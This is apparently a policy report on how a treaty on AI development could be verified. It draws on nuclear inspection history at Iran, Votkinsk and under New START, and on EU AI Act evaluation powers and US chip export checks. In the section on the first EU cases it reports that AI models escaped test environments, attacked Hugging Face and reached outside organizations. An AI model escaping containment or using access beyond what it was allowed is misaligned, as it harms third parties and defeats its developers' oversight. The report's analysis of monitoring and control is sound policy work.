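Grossi replied in a letter of 3 February 2026 that Iran could not make its cooperation conditional on the removal of "perceived threats". He offered to discuss special arrangements for the bombed sites within the existing agreement, and said Iran had not taken up the offer. France, Germany, Britain and the United States added in a joint statement to the Board, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), that no technical or nuclear safety reason currently prevented inspections, and that the obligations were "not negotiable". The three European governments had told the Board in March that they took no part in the strikes (*Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and UNSC resolutions in Iran*, 2026).

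The agency has the better legal argument. It reads the safeguards agreement as having no clause that lets Iran suspend it during a conflict. The Board found Iran in noncompliance the day before the first attack, so the attacks cannot explain all of Iran's failures. Iran has not even sent the written report on its uranium, which would not require inspectors to go near a damaged building. But the United States is demanding access while threatening further strikes, and the agency has argued its case for more than 17 months without getting inspectors into any of the bombed sites.

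### Access as part of a bargain

Iran first stopped observing the deal's limits, then ended the monitoring that came with the deal. It left ordinary inspections largely in place until the bombing, so access under the binding agreement lasted more than four years longer than access under the voluntary one.

The bargain was still useful because it gave the agency five years of monitoring at centrifuge workshops and other places that ordinary safeguards did not reach. Its weakness was that Iran could respond to broken promises about sanctions by restricting inspections, which left everyone less certain about what it was doing. Iran now treats even the binding inspections as something to trade. President Masoud Pezeshkian said in September 2026 that Iran was willing to accept verification, but only as part of a diplomatic agreement. Unlike North Korea, Iran has not announced that it is leaving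 the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it remains a member while withholding much of what the treaty requires.

An AI treaty should therefore exclude inspections from the obligations a government may suspend when another party breaks its commitments. If the United States broke a promise on chip exports, for example, China could refuse to approve American training runs until the dispute was over, but American inspectors would stay in Chinese data centers. Both sides would lose some computing, but each could still monitor the other. A government could still expel the inspectors, but doing so would be a clear violation of the treaty instead of a permitted response.

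### Inspections under the threat of force

Scher and colleagues' draft allows protective actions, up to military strikes on data centers, to deter cheating. The threat of such actions could also persuade a suspected government to admit inspectors, but Iran's experience shows that it can instead lead a government to keep them out.

*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, and Iranian officials have said that the country is no longer enriching uranium. But as a result of the strikes, the outside world lost track of the material those plants had already made. Whether the strikes were worthwhile depends largely on where the 440.9 kilograms are, and inspectors can no longer find that out.

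The trade-off between striking a facility and keeping inspectors' access could be worse with AI. Bombing a data center would destroy the chips inside, but not copies of a trained model stored elsewhere, and an operator who expected an attack could move some of the chips too. After a strike, other governments would need inspectors more, but the state they had bombed would be less willing to admit them.

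The draft also worsens the problem of target lists. The United States and China would both receive the chip register, and either could decide for itself that another member deserved a military strike. The two powers could probably accept this risk from each other because each can retaliate, but a smaller country would have more reason to worry. Large data centers are visible from space anyway, but a government that feared an attack might leave its smaller clusters off the register.

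A promise of protection would give such a government a reason to keep admitting inspectors. Members could agree never to attack a declared site while inspectors had full access to it and had reported no violation. The treaty could also settle in advance how inspectors would return to a damaged site, who would guarantee their safety, and how soon the state must admit them. Iran and the IAEA had to work out those terms in Cairo after the bombing, and their agreement lasted ten weeks.

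Such a promise would be credible only if the strongest members kept it. The February 2026 attack came two days after a round of talks that Grossi had attended to advise on verification, and other governments considering whether to negotiate over inspections will have noticed the timing.

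## Resident inspectors, from missile factories to data centers

In July 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up on a complete nuclear test ban because they could not agree on even a few inspection visits a year. In July 1988, American inspectors moved in beside a Soviet missile factory, and they and their successors watched its gates around the clock for 21 years. Large AI data centers may need the same kind of permanent monitoring.

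### Bargaining over visits in 1963

In August 1960, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States suggested 20, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*. Moscow withdrew its offer the next year, saying the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies".

A misunderstanding made the bargaining harder. The American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had two informal talks with a Soviet deputy foreign minister without an interpreter. The Soviets apparently believed afterward that Washington would accept two to four inspections a year, while Dean maintained that he had mentioned eight to ten. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* recounts that Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy in December 1962 to accept the lower offer, and that Kennedy replied that Dean had never made it. Two months later, Washington reduced its demand to seven inspections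 a year.

The two sides also discussed using instruments in place of people. Khrushchev would accept two or three automatic earthquake recorders, known as "black boxes", on Soviet soil. Kennedy's scientists wanted many more, and his science adviser warned that visits would still be necessary because too little was known about Soviet earthquakes. In ten private meetings in January 1963, the delegations got as far as exchanging noise levels at possible recording sites before Moscow ended the talks, according to the State Department's *258. Editorial Note*.

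That April, the United States and Britain reportedly proposed about 30 inspections over seven years. *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a newspaper report from the time, puts this at slightly more than four a year. The two sides were by then little more than one visit a year apart, so the number was unlikely to have been the main obstacle. On 15 July, Khrushchev told the American envoy, Averell Harriman, that he would permit no inspections, according to the State Department's *338. Editorial Note*. Ten days later, negotiators initialed a treaty that did not need inspectors.

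### What had changed by 1987

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned a class of ground-launched missiles. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 of them and the United States 846.

Mikhail Gorbachev, who had led the Soviet Union since 1985, wanted arms cuts quickly and did not share Khrushchev's fear of inspectors. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, his government accepted intrusive inspections in principle (Aerospace Corporation, 2021). In March 1987, American negotiators proposed "a permanent presence" at key installations (NZPA-Reuter, *U.S. seeks on-site policing of N-missiles pact*) and asked for inspections at "any time and place". To their surprise, the Soviets agreed, and in April Gorbachev offered more verification than the United States was prepared to accept (National Security Archive, *INF Treaty, 1987-2019*, 2019).

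Gorbachev also had a political reason to hurry. His adviser Alexander Yakovlev had argued in February that only a major new initiative would produce a deal before President Reagan left office. Distrust remained. The US Senate urged Secretary of State George Shultz not to go to Moscow that April because of a spy scandal at the American embassy. The scandal turned out to rest on coerced false confessions.

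As in the chemical weapons talks, the Americans had second thoughts once the Soviets agreed. Maynard Glitman, the chief American negotiator, recalls in ADST's *The INF Treaty Part III* (2016) that one version of the American proposal would have let Soviet inspectors demand entry to a Kellogg's cereal factory. Officials called this the "Fruit Loops problem", and Washington narrowed its demands. Glitman doubted that the Soviets meant all their offers and thought they were partly trying to look more open than the Americans. Even if he was right, the offers made Washington decide how much inspection it would accept at home.

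Inspectors also had an easier job than in 1963, because they were monitoring missiles several meters long at a factory whose location was known, rather than investigating suspicious tremors that could come from almost anywhere in the Soviet Union.

### At the factory gates

The first 24 American inspectors reached Votkinsk, a closed city in the Urals region, on 2 July 1988. The same day, 21 Soviet inspectors arrived in Magna, Utah, where a plant had made rocket motors for American Pershing II missiles. Each side could keep up to 30 people at the other's plant for up to 13 years, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter from an official American history. Glitman says experts expected the banned missiles to be obsolete by then. Inspectors could patrol the fence and watch the exits but could not enter the plant.

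Votkinsk was the harder case because it still assembled a permitted missile, the SS-25, that looked much like the banned SS-20. The two missiles left the factory in similar canisters on similar railcars. One way to tell them apart was the second stage, which was 2.87 meters long on the SS-20 and 3.07 meters long on the SS-25, so inspectors had to detect a 20-centimeter difference inside a closed canister.

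The treaty's inspection protocol, on the website of the Federation of American Scientists, sets out how they could do it:

1. The Soviets declared any shipment big and heavy enough to contain an SS-20, or its longest stage, before it reached the gate.
2. Inspectors could weigh and measure every vehicle that left. If it was too small or too light, they had to let it go.
3. If the Soviets said that a large vehicle held no such missile, they had to show that this was true.
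4. If they said that it held a permitted missile, inspectors could measure the canister and take an X-ray image of its contents.
5. Eight times a year, inspectors could also have a canister opened and look at the missile inside, without removing it.

The eight openings alone would not have been enough. Suppose the factory shipped 80 missiles a year. If one canister held an SS-20, eight random openings would have a 10% chance of finding it. With ten SS-20s among the 80, the chance of finding at least one rises to about 67%. X-raying every canister solves this problem because none goes unchecked.

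The plant could have only one main gate for missiles and at most two other exits, which the inspectors monitored with sensors. Aircraft could land inside the fence only in an emergency. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that the Americans had 28 television cameras at Votkinsk and an infrared scanner that measured vehicles, while the Soviets in Utah had only four cameras and a long striped pole.

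Life at Votkinsk was confined. Phyllis Sanders, an American nurse who worked there from 1991, wrote in a letter reprinted by the Federation of American Scientists that 30 people lived on about two and a half acres. They had to request permission a day ahead to go out, often did not get it, and always had an escort when they did. The Soviet inspectors in Utah chose a $1.6 million apartment complex with a swimming pool and a tennis court, according to another chapter of the history republished by the Federation.

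### The dispute over X-rays

The X-ray machine did not exist when negotiators wrote it into the treaty. One scientist had warned Glitman that a machine strong enough to X-ray a canister "would have to cook everything between Votkinsk and the Urals". American engineers built one, and it was ready for use at Votkinsk in January 1990, a year and a half after the inspectors arrived.

The Soviets did not agree that the scanner was ready. They raised concerns about radiation safety, joint operating procedures and the storage of the magnetic tapes. When a railcar carrying a missile came out on 1 March, they would not let the Americans scan it, so both sides agreed to leave it in a building where the inspectors could watch it. On 9 March, the Soviets announced that they were taking it away. The inspectors protested and used one of their rights to open the canister, but two more missiles left that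 day without being X-rayed.

Secretary of State James Baker complained to the Soviet foreign minister, and both governments sent experts to Votkinsk. After five days, they agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns without weakening the machine, which was working by the end of the month.

A data center treaty would face the same kind of dispute every time inspectors brought in a new sensor. Two features of the Votkinsk system would be useful. The inspectors had a second method when the first one failed, and the disputed missile stayed where they could see it for eight days. Chips can keep computing while inspectors watch them, so the equivalent would be to switch off the affected machines until the two sides had settled the dispute.

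### From Votkinsk to nothing

START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range missiles, kept the permanent posts but dropped the X-rays. Inspectors instead measured the canisters, looked inside them, and recorded the unique number on each missile, according to *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, a fact sheet from DTRA, the American defense agency that ran the monitoring. In January 1995, the United States began START monitoring at Votkinsk and at Pavlograd, Ukraine. It closed the Pavlograd post that May.

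The arrangement became one-sided in 2001. The INF posts closed on 31 May, and Russia had just lost its right to a START post in Utah because the United States no longer made the missile the post would have monitored. American inspectors stayed at Votkinsk, where Russia was still building missiles. Experts cited by AFP (2009) said Russia came to see this as an unequal concession by a weak Soviet Union.

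Arms Control Wonk's *Revisiting Votkinsk* (2009) reports that the George W. Bush administration conceded in November 2008 that the monitoring would end. The last American inspectors left on 4 December 2009, and Russia insisted that the next treaty have no factory monitoring, according to RIA Novosti's *Russia opposes monitoring of missile plants under new deal with U.S* (2009).

New START, which took effect in 2011, gave each side 18 short-notice inspections a year instead. Ten were for bases with deployed missiles or bombers, and eight were for places that held only non-deployed ones. At a missile base, inspectors could choose one missile and count its warheads, which the host could cover as long as inspectors could still see how many there were. Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuel missile left Votkinsk, so that American satellites could follow it, according to the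 Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

Both sides stopped visits during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Russia then refused to restart them. In February 2023, Russia suspended the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine. The United States responded by withholding its own data and refusing Russian inspectors. Satellites can count missile silos, but not the warheads inside a missile. Without visits, the United States could not confirm for three years running that Russia was keeping to the warhead limit, though it saw no sign that Russia had broken out of the treaty's limits, according to *The End of New START* by NTI, an American nonproliferation group.

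The INF Treaty ended in 2019 after the United States withdrew, and New START expired on 5 February 2026, so no missile treaty now gives Russia or the United States a right to inspect the other's sites. In November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Trump said that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, a much weaker commitment than letting 30 foreign inspectors live beside a factory.

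China has never joined a treaty that limits long-range nuclear weapons. It has hosted chemical inspectors, but never a permanent American inspection post like the one at Votkinsk.

### Whose inspectors?

The inspectors at Votkinsk and Magna worked for the rival government, as is usual in agreements between two states. Chennery and colleagues find that the parties' own inspectors do the work in 58 of the 61 bilateral arrangements (95%) in Uppsala University's database. The share falls to 53% in agreements with more members, and international bodies inspect under the rest. International bodies also run most of the challenge arrangements.

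Chennery and colleagues say that the database's 99 arrangements come from 31 agreements, while Andersson Sundén and colleagues say they come from 33 treaties. This difference doesn't affect the percentages. A bigger problem is that one treaty can contribute several arrangements, so the 61 bilateral arrangements are not 61 separate decisions. Many could reflect the habits of the same American and Soviet negotiators.

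The two groups draw different lessons. Chennery and colleagues recommend starting with bilateral oversight of AI labs by governments, although the data cover states inspecting other states. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new international inspectorate, because hundreds of pairs of countries could not easily organize visits to each other. They also find that international bodies use remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as states that inspect each other directly.

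Bilateral inspection seems the more realistic start for the two leading AI powers. An American government would probably trust its own inspectors in China more than an international agency's, and China would feel the same way. Smaller countries have more reason to want an international team, because it would not report directly to Washington or Beijing.

### What residents would add at a data center

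Inspectors at the gate of a data center could count the chips going in and out, which would be useful because missing chips might be on their way to a secret site. The Votkinsk inspectors could ignore any vehicle too small for a missile, but a server full of AI chips fits into an ordinary van, so inspectors at a data center would have to search far more of the vehicles.

Inspectors at the gate would also be unable to tell what the chips were computing. The closest equivalent to a missile leaving the factory is a trained model leaving over a network cable, which they could not see. A treaty would need to limit and monitor the cables, as the INF Treaty limited and monitored the factory exits.

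The inspectors would therefore have to work inside, as the draft agreement's clause on continuous verification allows. Sensors would do most of the watching, because a forbidden run can be quick and looks like any other work. Residents would be there for the things that sensors do badly:

- They would guard the sensors and network taps, and respond within minutes if a seal broke or a signal stopped.
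- They would watch technicians replace chips or move cables, since new cabling can turn separate groups of chips into one training machine.
- They could walk into a closed room before anyone had time to empty it.
- They could choose workload records for testing and see that the operator produced them.

Without resident inspectors, every broken sensor would lead to a dispute over when a team could fly in. The inspectors would still need working sensors, because on their own they could confirm little more than that the data center was running.

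### Inspectors who already live with an industry

American nuclear plants have had resident inspectors since the late 1970s. Each plant has at least two, who visit control rooms, read the operators' logbooks and watch the work, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) requires the plant to provide office space and to give inspectors "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees" once they have shown identification and met the safety and security rules. An unofficial copy of the rule from February 2026, on the website CustomsMobile, has the same wording, but the NRC is revising 47 of its regulations, according to a letter from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026).

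That sentence would be a good model for a data center license. It ties the inspector's access to that of the company's own employees, so the company can't restrict the inspector's access without also restricting its employees' access.

Slaughterhouses are a stricter precedent. Federal inspectors examine the animals and carcasses at American plants that sell meat across state lines, and if the government withdraws its inspectors, the plant has to stop slaughtering. This gives operators a strong reason to accommodate the inspectors. A rule that large AI clusters may run only while inspectors are present and their sensors are working would give cluster operators the same incentive.

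These precedents show that a business can run with a government official permanently on site, and that the official can see trade secrets without ruining the company. But neither industry has foreign inspectors, so the precedents don't show that the US government would give a Chinese official the same access. Governments could start with their own resident inspectors, who would work out the routines, and add foreign ones when a treaty took effect.

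### How many people it would take

Epoch AI's figures suggested that 13 large American sites held about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. At that average size, about 87 sites would hold all of it, so 100 sites is a reasonable round number for a world in which governments had gathered most AI chips into large data centers.

Keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes a little over four people working 40 hours each, or about five allowing for holidays and illness. At Votkinsk, each shift had four people, and inspectors always worked in pairs, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*. Keeping four people on duty at all times takes a staff of about 20, and interpreters, technicians and a nurse could easily bring that to the treaty's limit of 30.

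| Model | On duty at night | Staff at each site | Staff at 100 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two residents in working hours, as at a US nuclear plant | Nobody | 2 | 200 |
| One pair around the clock | 2 | 10 | 1,000 |
| A Votkinsk team | 4 | 30 | 3,000 |

These figures count the people in place at any time. DTRA's monitors usually served for 3, 6 or 18 weeks before going home. If inspectors spent half the year away from their sites, the payroll would double. Sites in third countries might also need both an American and a Chinese team.

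The middle row looks the most sensible. Two people are enough to guard sensors and answer an alarm, and a smaller group of specialists could travel between sites to handle anything that requires understanding training code. Even so, 1,000 inspectors is about ten times as many as the OPCW has, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. They add that the OPCW loses experienced people because it limits employment to seven years. An AI agency should avoid such a limit.

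Money is a smaller problem than recruitment. If 30 people at a site each earned $500,000, the low end for a senior AI engineer, they would cost $15 million a year. A site with 100,000 H100s at $30,000 each has $3 billion worth of chips, so the inspectors would cost half a percent of that each year. Most of them would not need to be AI engineers.

### Spies, safety and small sites

Khrushchev's objection to inspectors is stronger for data centers, because inspectors would work inside them, while at Votkinsk they were kept outside the factory. Someone who spends months inside a data center will learn how the company connects and cools its chips, and perhaps which technicians have debts. Some of the INF Treaty's precautions would still help. Under that treaty, the host could examine the inspectors' equipment, which was kept in storage that neither side could open alone. On visits to missile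 bases, the host's escorts took any photographs with the inspectors' cameras, and each side got a copy. A data center treaty could also keep resident inspectors in the equipment halls and away from researchers' offices, except when they had to approve a training run.

The host could also expel inspectors it accused of spying, and the INF protocol required the other side to remove them at once. A government could abuse such a rule to get rid of the best inspectors, as Iran did with the IAEA's, so a treaty should let the other side send a replacement within a day or two.

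Resident inspectors would also be in danger if relations collapsed. The INF protocol gave its inspectors diplomatic immunity from arrest, but that would not protect them in an attack, and the IAEA had to withdraw its inspectors from Iran when the strikes began. Scher and colleagues' draft allows military strikes on data centers, so a government might have to bomb a building with its own citizens inside. Calling them home first would warn the host. This would make surprise attacks on declared sites harder, which might make hosts more willing to accept resident inspectors. The sensors should be able to keep sending records after the inspectors leave.

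Unequal numbers of inspectors could cause trouble much sooner. If the United States had 60 of the large sites and China 25, Americans would complain about hosting more than twice as many foreign inspectors, even if it made sense to put inspectors where the chips are. Russia's resentment over Votkinsk suggests that such complaints can end an arrangement that works. The two governments could agree on the same total number of inspectors, let each decide where to put its own, and rely on sensors alone at the remaining sites.

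Small sites are the hardest to cover. A million H100s in clusters of 100 would fill 10,000 sites, and keeping two inspectors at each site around the clock would take 100,000 people, or one for every ten chips. If the same chips were in buildings of 10,000 each, the job would take only 1,000 inspectors. Moving small clusters into shared buildings is therefore much cheaper than guarding them where they are. Hospitals, armies and others that could not move their chips would have to accept sensors and short-notice visits.

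The agency would still need challenge inspections for undeclared sites. START I combined permanent posts with inspections of suspect sites, and after the post at Pavlograd closed, suspect-site inspections were the only kind left there.

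## Access that governments already have to AI companies and chips

No treaty lets a foreign inspector into a data center, but governments can already demand substantial access from AI companies and buyers of AI chips. The European Union can require a developer to hand over a model's code and weights. The United States can ask to check whether a foreign buyer still has the goods it bought. Governments nearly always use such powers on companies, under their own laws or as a condition of trade. These powers are therefore good evidence of what companies can tolerate, but much weaker evidence of what the United States and China would accept from each other.

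### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for these models, mainly through its AI Office.

The EU's AI Office can start by asking a developer for documents. Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024) covers the records the EU AI Act makes developers keep and any other information the Commission needs to judge compliance. If the documents aren't enough, or if the AI Office is investigating a Europe-wide risk, it can evaluate the model. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, a request for access must state its purpose, its reasons, a deadline and the fine for refusing. Unlike the American laws on chemical and nuclear inspectors, the article doesn't mention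 a warrant.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted two weeks before the powers took effect, sets out the details. Officials may ask for source code, model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state while they use it. They may ask for all the access that the company's own employees have, and for access beyond that. They can also make the company turn off logging of the evaluators' activity so that it can't study their tests. The Commission may appoint outside experts, and a company that doubts an expert's independence can object but can't veto the appointment.

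This gives deep access to a model, but neither text mentions entering premises or counting chips. "Infrastructure" probably means a connection to the servers more than physical access to them. An evaluator could know every parameter of one model without knowing that the company was training another in the next data hall.

A company that refuses to provide documents or access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) puts the maximum for refusals at 1%, but the official text (European Commission, *Article 101*) sets the same maximum for all offenses. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, 3% would be more than €9 billion.

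Fines are slow, however. The company gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can later cancel or change the fine. In urgent cases, the Commission can act faster by ordering interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings.

Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer quoted by MLex (2026), says that the AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market. That seems to conflict with the interim measures and with the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, which includes asking a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model among the powers it lists. His further point, that a restriction might not matter if people can still get the model online, is more convincing.

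### The first cases

OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that unreleased models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reported that one of its models had gained access to three outside organizations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the European Commission. According to press reports summarized in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the Commission's AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Its first requests to AI companies covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

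On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission has therefore not gone beyond requesting information in these two cases, although it can demand access to a model without first opening proceedings.

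The power to compel access could save time. The Commission had sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. But the unit in charge is small. The Next Web put it at 36 people when the powers took effect, about a third of the OPCW's number of inspectors. The Commission plans a European center for evaluating models, which it expects to be operational in 2027.

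A company's home government may also object. After the EU fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law, President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs. American companies accept European rules because they want European customers, but that doesn't mean the United States has agreed to them.

### Does the law reach a model in testing?

Both incidents happened during tests. Article 2(8) of the Act, as quoted by Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the company puts it on the market or into service. Some lawyers conclude that the Commission has no authority over what the two companies did.

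One main reply is that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and a model that is attacking another company's servers has plainly left the laboratory, whatever its developer intended. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, told MLex that the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" for escaped models. The other reply, from the Commission, is that using a model internally may count as placing it on the market. The Commission says it will judge each incident on its facts. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, thinks this is too uncertain for companies to rely on, and that lawmakers would have to update the Act if the exemption turned out to be broad.

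The first reply seems strong for these incidents, but it wouldn't help with an uneventful training run. Apollo Research argues that the Act applies once a company deploys a model internally, but even on that reading, it doesn't cover initial training. Developers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so the Commission may hear about a large run early. But it is unclear whether the Commission could examine the run during training, the period that would matter most for a halt treaty.

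### Proposals to put evaluators inside companies

An evaluator who gets access to a finished model for a few weeks may miss how the company built it, so the European Commission's AI Office is looking at "embedded evaluation", in which outside experts get employee-like access to a developer's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, invites proposals for an online workshop in January. It asks whether evaluators should see training data, incident records and models used only inside the company, and whether they should be told in advance about new training methods. It also asks who would settle disputes over an evaluation's scope and when a company could delay or redact the published findings. The call does not require any company to give evaluators access.

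The American proposal is more forceful but also not law. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If the size of the largest data center kept doubling every seven months, it would grow almost sixfold in that time.

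Embedded evaluators would come close to the whole-lab inspection that AI Frontiers proposed, except that none of them would represent a rival government. They could learn of a training run before it started, which makes them more useful for monitoring a halt than evaluators who only test finished models. A company could still hide a project in a building the evaluators didn't know about.

Belfield describes a national check on the chips themselves. An auditor would send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips in large data centers. A chip that didn't solve its puzzle in time might be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor wouldn't learn what the chip was computing. The penalty for rejecting oversight would be losing access to advanced chips, as in his plan for an international agency, but here it would fall on companies. The United States already uses the supply of chips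 as leverage abroad, though for a different purpose.

### American conditions on exported chips

American export law lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require a license before a company ships advanced chips to certain buyers, and attach conditions to that license. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, BIS has reviewed applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case since January 2026, instead of presuming it would refuse them as it did before.

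The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule produces some of the evidence a treaty agency would want. An independent laboratory must confirm the capabilities of every shipment before it leaves the United States. The buyer must screen its customers to prevent banned parties from using the chips remotely. The applicant must also list remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or several other places, or who have parent companies there. A foreign government would find these checks easy to accept, because the laboratory testing happens before export and the rest is paperwork.

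A Chinese company could also rent chips in another country instead of importing them. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a license for advanced chips used in data centers that provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also adds license requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule aims to stop companies from getting around export limits through data centers in third countries.

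To comply with the rule, an operator in Malaysia has to know which of its customers are Chinese and roughly how much computing they use. A halt treaty would need the same kind of customer records, so the rule may get operators used to keeping them. But the rule limits computing based on who the customer is, while a halt depends on what the chips are doing. The limit therefore covers a Chinese bank screening for fraud but not an American company training a dangerous model.

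The US government gets more direct access to the chips through its validated end-user program. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approves a foreign data center once, and exporters can then ship chips to it without a new license for each sale. In return, the operator agrees to let American officials review the site. In January 2025, BIS added baseline security duties for these operators but delayed some of them until January 2026, according to JD Supra. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce certain new requirements from its wider January 2025 rule on AI exports, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The security duties may therefore be weaker in practice than as written.

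Accepting a site review is a business decision for the operator, which gets chips sooner and can leave the program if the visits become too much trouble. The operator's government has made no commitment, although it would have to let the officials into the country.

### American checks in China

American officials also make end-use checks, in which they visit foreign buyers of controlled goods before or after a shipment. The officials confirm that the buyer is a genuine business and that the goods are where the exporter said they would be. Some of the buyers are in China, so these checks are the nearest thing to one rival inspecting the other's chips.

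The officials have no authority in China. Under a 2004 understanding, they can make visits only when China's Ministry of Commerce arranges them, and the ministry sends its own people along.

In October 2022, BIS set penalties for such delays. If a government had not allowed a check within 60 days of the request, BIS would put the company on its Unverified List, which makes American goods harder to buy. After another 60 days, it would begin moving the company to the Entity List, which is much more restrictive. Visits in China went ahead, and in August 2023 BIS took 27 Chinese companies off the Unverified List after checking them. Russia kept refusing checks, and some Russian companies ended up on the Entity List.

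On the five details that determine the strength of an inspection, these visits look quite different from a European evaluation:

| | EU model evaluation | American check in China |
|---|---|---|
| Who can trigger it | The AI Office | BIS |
| Who can block it | Nobody, legally; a company can refuse and risk a fine | The Chinese government |
| Notice | A deadline set in each request | Up to 60 days without a penalty, under the 2022 policy |
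| What officials may see | Code, weights and the systems that host the model | The buyer and the goods |
| What follows a refusal | A fine of up to 3% of turnover | Trade restrictions on the company |

China's cooperation suggests that powers over companies can reveal something about governments. Beijing let officials from its main rival into Chinese companies, and domestic regulation in Europe or America could not have shown that it would. China also has no vote on the penalty for refusal, which is an advantage over Scher and colleagues' draft.

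But China agreed to these visits one at a time, to keep its companies supplied. It can stop them at any time without breaking a treaty, and the United States has no leverage over a company that is already on the Entity List or can buy Chinese chips instead. American chipmakers' customers in the United States don't have to show their servers to Chinese officials, so the checks don't show what inspections the United States would accept.

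They would also be a poor way to verify a halt, since finding chips doesn't show what those chips have computed. About 200 H100s could complete a training run at the draft treaty's upper limit in the 60 days before any penalty. Officials would also have no export record showing where to find smuggled chips.

The January rule could be used to test how much more inspection China would accept. BIS could offer quicker licenses to Chinese data centers that let inspectors attach a sealed device recording how heavily the imported chips are used, without revealing what they compute. If Beijing refused even that in exchange for H200s, treaty drafters should expect difficulty getting inspectors access to its workload records. If it agreed, it would probably ask for something similar in American data centers, and Washington's answer would be at least as informative to the drafters.
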